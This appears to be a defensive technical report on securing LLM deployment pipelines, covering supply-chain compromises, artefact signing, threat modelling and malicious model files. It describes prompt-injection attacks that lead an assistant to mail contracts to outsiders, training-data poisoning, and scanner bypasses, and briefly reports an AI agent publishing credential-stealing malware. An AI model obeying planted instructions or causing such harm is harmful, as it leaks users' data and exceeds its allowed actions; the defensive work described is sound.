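# Securing AI deployment pipelines against tampering and data theft: threat models, artefact signing and red-team tests

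## What an AI deployment pipeline consists of and how it can be attacked

An AI deployment pipeline is the chain of files, software, services and people that turns a trained model into a running application. Training produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Before anyone can use the model, somebody has to copy the weights to a server, install software to run them, write instructions for the model and connect it to documents and other programs. Any file the pipeline uses or produces is an artefact, such as the weights, a software package, a prompt template or a tool definition.

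The supply chain for ordinary software consists mostly of packages that other people wrote. For systems that use large language models (LLMs), *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of published security advisories, adds pre-trained models, training datasets, fine-tuning pipelines, prompt templates and orchestration frameworks. Some of these are much harder to inspect than code, because a reviewer can read a suspicious script line by line but can't find tampering by reading several billion model weights.

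The running example is a company that builds an assistant for its own staff. The assistant answers questions about contracts and internal rules, sends e-mail and searches the web. Routine questions go to an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Harder ones go to models hosted by outside providers. The company's engineers wrote a few thousand lines of code for the assistant, and nearly everything else in it came from outside the company.

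### From download to running service

The model comes from a public hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. The engineers choose a quantised model, a copy that holds the weights at lower precision to save memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The download is a folder containing the weights, configuration files, a tokeniser (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and sometimes scripts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes security problems in each of these. For example, a repository can contain code that runs as soon as the model loads, and an altered tokeniser can change how dangerous strings reach the model.

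*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which presents a system for checking models as they load, lists three places where an attacker can alter such a folder: in transit, at the hub, and on the user's own storage. For the third, it cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. A check at download can't detect tampering during the months that the file then spends on a company disk.

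The assistant's code also needs Python packages, which the engineers install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection. Installing most packages also installs others they depend on. Every installation can bring in new code unless the engineers keep a lock file, which fixes the exact package versions (PyPI, 2026).

An automated build and release system, known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), assembles the application each time the company's code changes. It fetches the packages, runs tests and packs everything into a container image, a bundle of code, packages and operating-system files that a server can start as one unit. It then uploads the image to a registry, and the production servers fetch it from there. To do this unattended, the build system holds access tokens, strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a login. Anyone who obtains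 a token can do whatever it permits until it expires or its owner revokes it. The build system is a valuable target because it holds these tokens and controls what runs in production.

When the server starts the image, the model runs inside a layer of ordinary application code that builds prompts, formats answers and adds notices or citations. Developers often copy this layer from example projects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studies an attacker who publishes a modified example for others to reuse. Such an attack can change what users see even when the weights are exactly as the model's developer released them.

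### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks which supplier contracts end this year and wants the list mailed to the finance team. The application code first assembles the text that the model will read, starting with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions on the assistant's role and limits. The code then searches the document store. An embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the store returns the passages whose numbers are closest. The code adds these passages and the question to the text. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) counts the embedding service, the database and the document collection among the external components that an attacker could target.

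The text then goes to the local model or to a gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests to several model providers and holds the keys for accessing them. The model may return an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs, here the e-mail tool, a recipient and a message. The model cannot send the message itself, so application code reads the call, carries it out with the company's credentials, appends the result to the text and runs the model again. If the call is to the web tool, the result is a web page that anybody could have written.

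Tools are usually packages as well, with the same weaknesses. Postmark, an e-mail delivery company, has warned of a fake connector that used its name. The package built up trust over 15 versions, and then version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of each e-mail to an outside server. The security firm Koi, which found the package, pointed out that an AI assistant could not detect the copying because the tool returned only a report of success.

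### Tampering and exfiltration

Tampering is an unauthorised change to an artefact, a configuration or data in transit. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of data, keys or model weights out of the system. An integrity check can detect tampering, but exfiltration may leave every file unchanged, so the defender also has to monitor outgoing data. Attackers often tamper with a system in order to exfiltrate from it, and a case from November 2026 shows the steps.

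Agent-framework is Microsoft's open-source Python package for building AI agents. On 17 November, somebody uploaded two altered releases of it to PyPI. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (McCarthy, Piper and Read, 2026), the first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30. The added code ran every time Python started on a machine with either release installed, even if nobody used an agent. It collected passwords, keys and access tokens, including those for AI providers and model hubs, and sent them in a single web request to a public site that records whatever it receives.

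The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, which at the usual rate would mean about 220 in those 55 minutes. McCarthy, Piper and Read confirmed that the attacker's free account on the receiving site captured at most 50 requests. However, a single request could carry working keys to a company's cloud account, build system and registry. Cleanup is also difficult because changing the stored passwords does not cancel the new tokens that the code requested from the cloud platform, as the security firm SafeDep explained in The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Microsoft (2026) closed the project's code repository as a precaution. It advised affected companies to rebuild their environments and renew any credentials that the code might have reached, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

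If the example company had built its assistant on this package without a lock file, and a build had run during that hour, the malicious code would have run inside the build system, which holds the token for uploading images. A thief with that token could alter the next image, so exfiltration can lead to further tampering. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), an exposed key that nobody had revoked similarly led to a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, in October 2026.

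### Digests, keys and signatures

Most defences against tampering depend on hash functions. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length digest from an input of any length. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits for both a one-line prompt and a 16-gigabyte model, and if any byte of the input changes, so does the digest. Gan and Ghodsi name two properties that make this useful for security. An attacker cannot feasibly find two inputs with the same digest (collision resistance) or work back from a digest to an input that produces it (preimage resistance). Comparing digests is therefore as good as comparing whole files, provided the expected digest comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. If a hub displays a file and its digest on the same page, an intruder at the hub can replace both.

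Signatures deal with that problem. The producer of an artefact generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The producer then computes the digest d = H(m), where m is the artefact and H is a hash function, and the signature s = Sign(private key, d). The consumer recomputes H(m) from the bytes on disk and runs Verify(public key, H(m), s). The check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. A model consists of many files, so its producer normally signs a manifest, which lists the files and their digests.

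The consumer still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a key belongs to a certain person, organisation or build job. A second authority may certify the first, and so on up a chain to an authority that the consumer's software already trusts. Because attackers can steal private keys, the open-source system Sigstore offers keyless signing. A person logs in with an existing account, or a build job identifies itself, and then signs with a key that lasts only a few minutes. Sigstore also enters each signing event in a transparency log, a public append-only record that anyone can check. The log does not prevent forgery, but a producer who monitors it will notice a signature in their name that they did not make.

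An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim records the process and inputs used to make the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Every claim carries the identity of whoever makes it, and the consumer must first decide whether to trust that identity. A valid signature then shows that nobody altered the files between signing and checking. It does not reveal earlier alterations, so CoSAI wants producers to sign as early as possible. A signature also doesn't guarantee anything about a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

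The choice of check matters. In the agent-framework case, comparing the download with PyPI's digest would have found nothing wrong, because PyPI was serving the file the attacker had uploaded. But McCarthy, Piper and Read found no matching release in Microsoft's code repository, and the first upload lacked a file that legitimate releases include. They infer that somebody may have built it outside the normal release process, though the root cause was unconfirmed when they wrote. If they are right, an installer that required an attestation from Microsoft's own build job would have rejected the package.

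### Instructions and data in one sequence

Signatures protect files, but an attacker can still manipulate a language model through its input. The model receives the system prompt, the employee's question, the contract passages and the web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to respect them, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers have still got models to follow planted instructions.

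Prompt injection is text in a model's input that gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text where the model will later read it, without using the system directly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. An attacker could target the company's assistant in the same way through a supplier's contract, an incoming e-mail or a web page.

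SQL injection exploits a similar confusion in older software. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless application pastes them into its own query. Parameterised queries solve this by sending the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never reads a value as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats prompt injection as the newest attack of this kind, with the difference that SQL has a grammar by which a parser can tell commands from values, and natural language has none. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally clean fix. On this view, a language model is more like an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. Both sources still recommend placing the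 firm limits outside the model.

It is less clear whether the weakness is permanent. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation. The proof does not cover architectures that enforce separation, and it does not establish how often attacks will succeed. Even enforced separation would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that hostile data can do damage through a tool's inputs even when the model follows no outside instruction. For example, a false address for the finance team planted in a document would be enough to make the model send the contract list to a stranger.

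David C suggests judging the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The assistant can read contracts and send e-mail, so an attacker could use it to send contracts to themselves, even if every signature in the pipeline were still valid.

### What threat modelling, signing and red-teaming contribute

A threat model systematically describes what a system protects, who might attack it, by which routes, and what stops them. For the assistant, the engineers would draw the path of each artefact and each request and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that do not trust each other equally. Data crosses such a boundary when it moves from the hub to the company disk, or from a web page into the prompt. Checklists such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six kinds, help the engineers find routes they would otherwise miss. They can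 then see where defences belong and where they have none.

Signing defends the boundaries where artefacts enter the pipeline. If the company decides beforehand whose signatures it accepts, and checks them shortly before use, a swapped model or package will fail the check. A signature on a supplier's e-mail can at best establish who sent it. The company can find out whether the text will mislead the model only by testing the model with it.

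In red-teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission. They set a goal, such as sending a marked test document to an outside address, and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal. The test covers the assistant as deployed, with its prompts, tools and permissions together. The rate describes only the attacks the team tried, so if the team did not adapt its attacks to the defence, a low rate is weak evidence about an attacker who will.

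## Drawing up a threat model of an LLM system

A threat model is most useful while engineers are still designing a system, when they can easily move a key or drop a tool. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026), a short guide to threats against language models, relies on a framework of four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job? For the company's assistant, answering them means listing the assets, drawing how data moves, marking the trust boundaries, looking for threats wherever data crosses one, ranking those threats, and giving each a control and a test.

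### Assets and data flows

An asset is anything the company would mind losing, leaking or finding altered. The assistant's assets include the supplier contracts, the employees' questions (which can reveal a planned takeover or dismissal), the keys at the gateway, the build system's upload token, and the power to send e-mail in the company's name. The answers are also an asset because people act on them. The local model's weights need not be secret because anyone can download them, but the company cares whether somebody has altered its copy. If the engineers trained the model further on the contracts, the weights would also need to be secret, because someone could extract parts of the text from them.

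A data-flow diagram shows where the assets sit and how they move. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, list its four kinds of element: external entities, processes, data stores and data flows. An external entity is a person or system that the engineers do not control. A process does something with data, and a data store keeps it. Here is a simplified diagram of the assistant, without the replies:

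```
OUTSIDE THE ENGINEERS' CONTROL     |   WITHIN IT
Model hub -------- weights --------|-> Model store --> Local model
PyPI ------------- packages -------|-> Build system --> Image registry --> Application
Suppliers -------- contracts ------|-> Document store --> Application
Websites --------- pages ----------|-> Application
Employees -------- questions ------|-> Application --> Local model or gateway
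Model providers <- prompts --------|-- Gateway
Recipients <------ e-mail ---------|-- Application
```

How to draw the model itself is less obvious. In *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025) examined a medical assistant based on openCHA, an open-source framework for health agents. In their version, a downloaded model runs on the operator's own servers. They drew the model as a process rather than a data store because it handles users' input and plans what other components do. Drawing it as a store would have left out the threats of somebody impersonating the components it deals with and of the model gaining access it should not have. A model hosted by an outside provider would have been an external entity. The company's assistant uses both local and externally hosted models, so its diagram needs a process for the local model, a separate store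 for the weights on disk, and an external entity for each provider.

### Trust boundaries

Nagaraja and Bahsi ended up with five external entities, seven processes, four data stores, 33 data flows and eight trust boundaries. They generally trust the components inside a boundary and don't analyse them directly, but they examine every flow that crosses one. This keeps the work manageable, but a badly placed boundary will hide threats. The vertical line in the diagram above puts the model store on the trusted side, so nobody would ask what happens if an employee alters a file there, as the intern at ByteDance did. With a second line around the store, the flow from store to server crosses a boundary, so the engineers will want a check each time the server loads the model.

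The model also needs its own trust boundary. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one and treated both the model's inputs and its outputs as untrusted. In the assistant, the application should therefore treat a tool call from the model as an untrusted request, because a supplier's text may have influenced it.

Their treatment of the model repository does not transfer as well. They leave tampering inside the repository to service-level agreements, contracts in which a supplier promises a certain standard of service. A company that downloads a free model from a public hub usually has no such contract, so it has to check the files itself.

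### STRIDE letter by letter

In 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft described STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Nagaraja and Bahsi go through the diagram one element at a time and consider only the threats that apply to each. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities; tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows; and all six apply to processes.

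*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of each letter. It examines custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and web connections.

Spoofing means pretending to be someone or something else. When a custom GPT contacted a site, ChatGPT showed users only the site's domain, so a malicious developer could direct them to a hostile page on GitHub while they saw just GitHub's trusted name. The company faces a similar threat if a stranger opens an account on the model hub under a name close to the real developer's.

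Tampering can affect stored files, data in transit or a running process, and it may not show up in ordinary use. Tao and colleagues describe a custom GPT that checks grammar as promised but returns a malicious file when the user asks for an edited Word document. A tester who only pasted sentences into the chat would find nothing wrong. Altered weights or packages can also misbehave only on certain requests, so a few normal answers are weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model. The study also covers users who alter content that a custom GPT shares with other users. The assistant's document store is shared in this way, so anyone who can add a supplier's contract to it can influence the answers that every employee gets about that supplier.

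Nagaraja and Bahsi also classify prompt injection as tampering. They place it at two points in their diagram: the data flow from the user to the web application, where they suggest an input filter, and the model process, where they suggest further training of the model. Different teams usually run these two defences, so the diagram shows which teams need to coordinate. But the tampering category suggests an integrity check, which cannot catch an instruction that the supplier wrote into the contract. Elevation of privilege may be a better category, because the instruction lets the supplier use an e-mail tool without authorisation.

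Information disclosure means that data reaches someone who should not have it. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, a user asks a custom GPT to correct a tax form, and the GPT copies the form into a file of its own while the reply shows only the corrections. Users could also list and copy the files that developers had uploaded, because the platform kept them in the same virtual machine that ran users' code. Tao and colleagues blame the lack of separation between users' and developers' data.

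For the assistant, the engineers would ask about disclosure at every store and every outgoing flow. They would check whether the document store returns passages that the employee is not allowed to read, whether the logs keep whole prompts and who can open them, and what the outside providers receive. Running a model locally keeps prompts in-house, as Nagaraja and Bahsi point out, whereas a hosted model adds the risks of a stolen key or a server that poses as the provider. The e-mail and web tools need the closest attention because both can send text to strangers.

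Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. Tao and colleagues found that the same user's sessions ran on machines with different identifiers, and they suspect that the platform kept poor logs. This is weak evidence because OpenAI could link sessions to accounts in records that users never see. The company deploying the LLM can address repudiation in its own system by logging which employee's question led to each tool call.

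Denial of service makes a system unavailable, for example when a user gets it to run a program that copies itself until the machine has no resources left. An attacker can also run up the bill for a hosted model. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights one should not have. If the assistant searches the document store with its own credentials, which give access to every contract, an employee can read a forbidden contract by asking about it.

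### What PHANTOM-B adds for the model

STRIDE has no category for wrong answers that a model gives when nobody is attacking it. Shostack wrote PHANTOM-B for people who call a language model, whether they run it themselves or use a provider's. The letters stand for prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases.

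Several of these threats concern the people who build and use the model. Anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person, would lead the assistant's engineers to write "never send contracts outside the company" in the system prompt and expect it to obey like a conscientious colleague. Over-reliance means accepting output because checking it takes time. A typical case would be an employee who mails the contract list to the finance team without noticing that the model has left out two suppliers (a hallucination, in the broad sense of output at odds with the facts). If the finance team asks why they are missing, the company faces the problem of non-explainability. Shostack warns against asking the model, which will produce a plausible explanation rather than an accurate one.

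Training issues include poisoned data. Shostack cites research in which roughly 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of very different sizes. A company that only uses a model cannot change the training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing a model and test for biases that matter in its own use.

Shostack shows the scope of PHANTOM-B with a system much like the assistant, in which a company downloads weights from Hugging Face and runs them on its own server. PHANTOM-B applies to the front end and to the program that runs the model. STRIDE applies to the whole system, and only STRIDE covers the download, the training and the client's connection. In the assistant, only STRIDE would cover the build system, the image registry, the gateway's keys and the permissions on the document store. The M in PHANTOM-B, for missing security engineering, is a reminder to go back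 and analyse these parts.

PHANTOM-B deliberately contains no defences. Shostack intends the letters as prompts for finding threats rather than categories for sorting them, so it does not matter much if a threat fits under two. It is unknown whether people who use PHANTOM-B find more threats than people who don't, and Shostack's advice is to try it.

### Catalogues of known attacks

A team using a mnemonic to list threats will list only those its members can think of. They can check their list against catalogues of attacks that others have found.

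MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), which sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage) and technique (how). The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Under supply-chain compromise, it has separate entries for hardware, software, data, models, container registries and agent tools, which together cover most of the artefacts in the assistant's diagram. Its entry on unsafe artefacts includes tokeniser settings and chat templates, which arrange messages into the format a model expects. An attacker who alters a template does not have to exploit a software bug, because the program that runs the model may process the altered template exactly as its designers intended. Checking only the weights would miss this change, so the check needs to cover every file in the model's folder.

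MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes an attacker who publishes a legitimate component, waits until people use it and then releases a malicious update. The fake Postmark connector followed this pattern. MITRE notes that companies often check a component most closely when they first consider using it, so the threat model should cover updates separately.

ATLAS also labels each technique by the evidence for it, a feature that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that attackers have used it in an incident. In the July release, hardware compromise is feasible, an overwritten container image is demonstrated, and compromised models, software, data and agent tools are all realized. The labels help with ranking threats, but they don't measure frequency,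 since one incident is enough for a technique to be labelled "realized".

According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 to about 101 and 57 by May 2026. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes a release every month, so a threat model should record which release it is based on.

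OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes shorter lists for developers. OWASP (2026) released a new top ten for LLM applications in August. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents in December 2025. The table below pairs entries from the two lists by number, not by subject.

| No. | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications |
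|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
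| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The assistant sends e-mail, so its engineers need both lists. For each entry, they would look for where in the diagram it could occur. They would leave out insecure communication between agents because there is only one agent. They would keep hidden context exposure, for which OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover the system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved text, and therefore keeping secrets out of them.

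OWASP's entries overlap. Shostack complains that it had separate entries for leaked system prompts and sensitive information, although both are information disclosure. The 2026 edition has widened the system prompt entry but still keeps the two separate. The overlap is harmless in a checklist, but it makes the number of applicable entries a poor measure of risk.

### Ranking the threats

In principle, threats are ranked by their probability multiplied by the damage they would do. Few companies have good figures for either, so many use ratings of high, medium and low. An attack tree makes the guesswork easier to inspect. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches break it down into steps whose probabilities people can estimate one at a time. Every leaf probability in this example is assumed, and each is conditional on the earlier steps in its branch having succeeded.

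```
GOAL: contract text reaches an outsider within a year            0.13

EITHER planted instructions (all three steps)                    0.090
    hostile text enters something the model reads                0.50  assumed
    the model follows it at least once                           0.20  assumed
    the e-mail tool sends to the outside address                 0.90  assumed

OR a malicious package or tool (all three steps)                 0.024
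    an attacker publishes an altered release                     0.10  assumed
    a company build installs it                                  0.30  assumed
    the server lets it connect to an outside address             0.80  assumed

OR a stolen document-store key (both steps)                      0.020
    an attacker obtains the key                                  0.05  assumed
    the key works from outside the company network               0.40  assumed
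```

When a branch requires every step to succeed, its probability is the product of the step probabilities, so the first branch comes to 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.09. Any one branch is enough to reach the goal, so if the branches are independent, the total probability of reaching it is 1 − (1 − 0.09)(1 − 0.024)(1 − 0.02), or about 0.13.

The least certain number is the probability that the model follows a planted instruction. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.20, the total falls to 6.5 percent, and if it is 0.60, the total rises to 30 percent. If the application lets the e-mail tool send only to approved addresses, the probability of the last step in that branch falls from 0.90 to an assumed 0.05, and the total stays between about 4 and 6 percent across the whole range. The engineers can therefore choose this control without first determining how often the model follows planted instructions.

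Test results need care here because a red team measures success per attempt, while the attack tree covers a year. An attack that works in 2 percent of independent attempts has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent, chance of working at least once in 50 attempts.

Real incidents can also show where a control would help most. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, onto ATLAS to find the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. In the assistant's tree, the first two branches both end with data leaving the company's systems, so limiting outgoing traffic could obstruct both.

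### A control and a test for each threat

The table shows a possible threat model for the assistant, ranked by judgement with the most urgent threats at the top. Planted instructions come first because any supplier or website owner can attempt them, and malicious packages come second because they can expose many keys at once. The letters refer to STRIDE categories.

| Threat | Route | Asset | Control | Test |
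|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planted instructions (T, I, E) | Contract or web page → model → e-mail tool | Contracts | Application allows only approved recipients | Plant harmless instructions; count the attempts in which a marked document gets out |
| 2. Malicious package (T, I) | PyPI → build system | Access tokens, container image | Lock file; attestation from the producer's own build | Offer the build a harmless package without an attestation; it must refuse |
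| 3. Tool that turns malicious in an update (T, I) | Tool registry → application | E-mails | Fixed versions; review of every update; limits on outgoing traffic | Release a harmless test update that contacts an unapproved address; the connection must fail |
| 4. Altered model folder (T) | Hub or company disk → model server | Answers, server | Signed manifest of all files, checked at every load | Change one byte in each file in turn; loading must fail |
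| 5. Overwritten container image (T) | Build system → registry → server | Running service | Server verifies the image's signature and digest | Upload an unsigned image under the usual name in a test environment; the server must refuse it |
| 6. Stolen gateway key (S, I) | Gateway or logs → outsider | Provider accounts, prompts | Short-lived keys that work only from the company network | Use a test key from elsewhere; the call must fail and raise an alarm |
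| 7. Employee reads a forbidden contract (I, E) | Question → document store | Restricted contracts | Store applies the employee's own permissions | Ask for a marked passage from an account without access |
| 8. False address for the finance team (S, T) | Document → input of the e-mail tool | Contract list | Application takes addresses from the staff directory | Plant a false address; the mail must still go to the right one |
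| 9. Wrong answer that nobody checks (PHANTOM-B) | Model → employee → finance team | Business decisions | Application shows source passages; employee confirms before sending | Ask questions with known answers; count the errors that get through |
| 10. Costly requests (D) | Employee account → gateway | Budget, availability | Spending limit per user | Exceed the limit with a test account |

A control that depends on the model's good behaviour should appear in this table only if a second control backs it up. Against threat 1, the approved list works even if the model has followed the planted text, because the application applies the list after the model has finished. The list would not help against threat 3, where the tool itself copies the e-mail.

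### How far to trust the result

Tao and colleagues provide the best evidence that STRIDE finds real weaknesses in LLM applications. They identified 26 attack vectors and fully or partly validated 19 in real-world settings, leaving others untested because a test might have harmed the live platform. They also found actual cases among public custom GPTs. Their results cover only 15 named attacks, so the total of 26 appears to count several of them once for each party that could carry them out. "Validated" means only that an attack is possible, not that it often succeeds.

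Nagaraja and Bahsi did not test any of the threats they identified, and they left countermeasures for later work. For lack of space, they published their analysis of only one element of each kind. Their study is a useful worked example of the method, but it cannot show that their list of threats is correct or complete.

Neither study establishes how many threats the analysts missed. Tao and colleagues consider three situations, in which the custom GPT, the user or both are malicious. Their scheme has no separate category for an outsider, such as a supplier who plants text in a contract. Nagaraja and Bahsi include indirect prompt injection, but they assume that the model's output is trustworthy and leave out over-reliance. A team that copied either scheme would overlook something that matters for the assistant.

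The attack tree above leaves out the web tool. A model that follows planted instructions could put contract text into a web request instead of an e-mail. If this route works with an assumed probability of 0.60, restricting e-mail recipients leaves a total risk of about 10 percent, twice the figure calculated earlier. Analysts who combine several methods will probably miss less than those who use only one. For example, OWASP's entry on excessive agency would have prompted the engineers to consider every tool. However, a red team that is free to choose its own route is a better check, because it does not start from the analysts' list.

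Critics also say that rankings are mere opinion. OWASP based its earlier lists on practitioners' judgement, but for 2026 it compared their vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, the vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The two agreed on sensitive information disclosure and differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom in the practitioners' vote and near the top in the incident data.

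Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few attackers tried it or if the databases recorded an injection under the leak it caused. The company should not take its priorities from either ranking. It can instead vary the doubtful numbers in the tree and see whether the choice of control changes.

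There is no agreed way to measure the quality of a threat model, as Jedrzejewski and colleagues point out, so attempts at automation are also hard to judge. Their proposed system, ThreMoLIA, would give a language model the design documents, earlier threat models and catalogues such as ATLAS, and then run checks on the threat model it writes. The only trial they report is a single session with ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo on a simple application. The output referred to OWASP and ATLAS and included a question about whether to cover the whole system or one component, but they did not score the result. That model is now several generations old, so the trial is almost no evidence of what current ones could do. People can also over-rely on a generated threat model, as they can on any other output. In a more recent anecdote from Shostack, a student called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" although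 it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

Automation might help most with keeping diagrams up to date. An engineer can easily connect a new tool to the assistant, leaving the diagram without a flow that may carry contracts to an outsider. ThreMoLIA would regenerate the threat model whenever a component is added and ask the team to review it. A company can get part of the benefit without a language model by keeping the diagram next to the code and having the build system reject any new tool or outside connection that the diagram doesn't include. This check would miss changes made elsewhere, such as a provider replacing the model behind the gateway, so the diagram also needs a fixed review date.

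## How a model file can carry malicious code or altered behaviour

A downloaded model folder can contain code that runs when the server loads the model. An attacker can also make the assistant misbehave without such code by changing the weights or the files around them, such as the template that formats each conversation. File scanners mainly look for code, so a clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model will behave as intended than that the folder contains no malicious code.

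### Code that runs when the model loads

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and each file contains instructions that a small interpreter inside Python runs in sequence to rebuild an object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with inputs stored in the file. Libraries need this to rebuild complicated objects, but the function can also be one that runs operating-system commands. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) explain in *ShadowPickle* that an attacker can use these instructions to run any code on the machine that loads the file. On the assistant's server, such code could read the contracts before anyone asked a question.

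A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. Its header lists the shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), and the raw numbers follow. The loader copies these numbers into memory. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) points out that the loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header. This prevents anyone from appending a program after the weights. Someone could still hide malware in the least significant bits of the weights, but another program would have to extract and run it.

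Two loading options bring the risk back. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, loads pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only functions on a fixed list, and one of the options, `weights_only=False`, turns this mode off. Pradhan and colleagues cite a test in which the restricted mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face because they used functions outside the list, and some popular providers require users to turn it off. People who routinely turn it off for harmless models will probably do so for a malicious one too.

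The other option is `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows a model's configuration file to point to Python files in the same repository. That code runs before the library reads any weights, so storing the weights as safetensors does not help. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security firm JFrog found. On 24 November, an AI agent published a fake Llama model whose files stole credentials. The code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed its operator's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

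### How scanners work and what they miss

A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they import against a list of forbidden or permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and monitors what it does to the operating system. Dynamic scanning takes more computing power and can miss code that stays inactive when it detects a test environment.

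Lists of forbidden functions are easy to get around because Python and its libraries offer many ways to do the same thing. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates two bypasses. One file used a harmless-looking library function that the list omitted, and another reached a forbidden function through a permitted module. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested four scanners on 133 exploitable functions, and the best scanner missed 89 percent of them.

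Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 malicious models and 3,000 popular models that they took to be harmless.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Static, forbidden functions | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| ModelScan | Static, forbidden functions | 3,000 (100%) | 0 |
| Fickling | Static, permitted functions | 0 | 2,834 (94%) |
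| PyTorch's restricted mode | Permitted functions, enforced at loading | 961 (32%) | 54 (2%) |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 319 (11%) | 0 |

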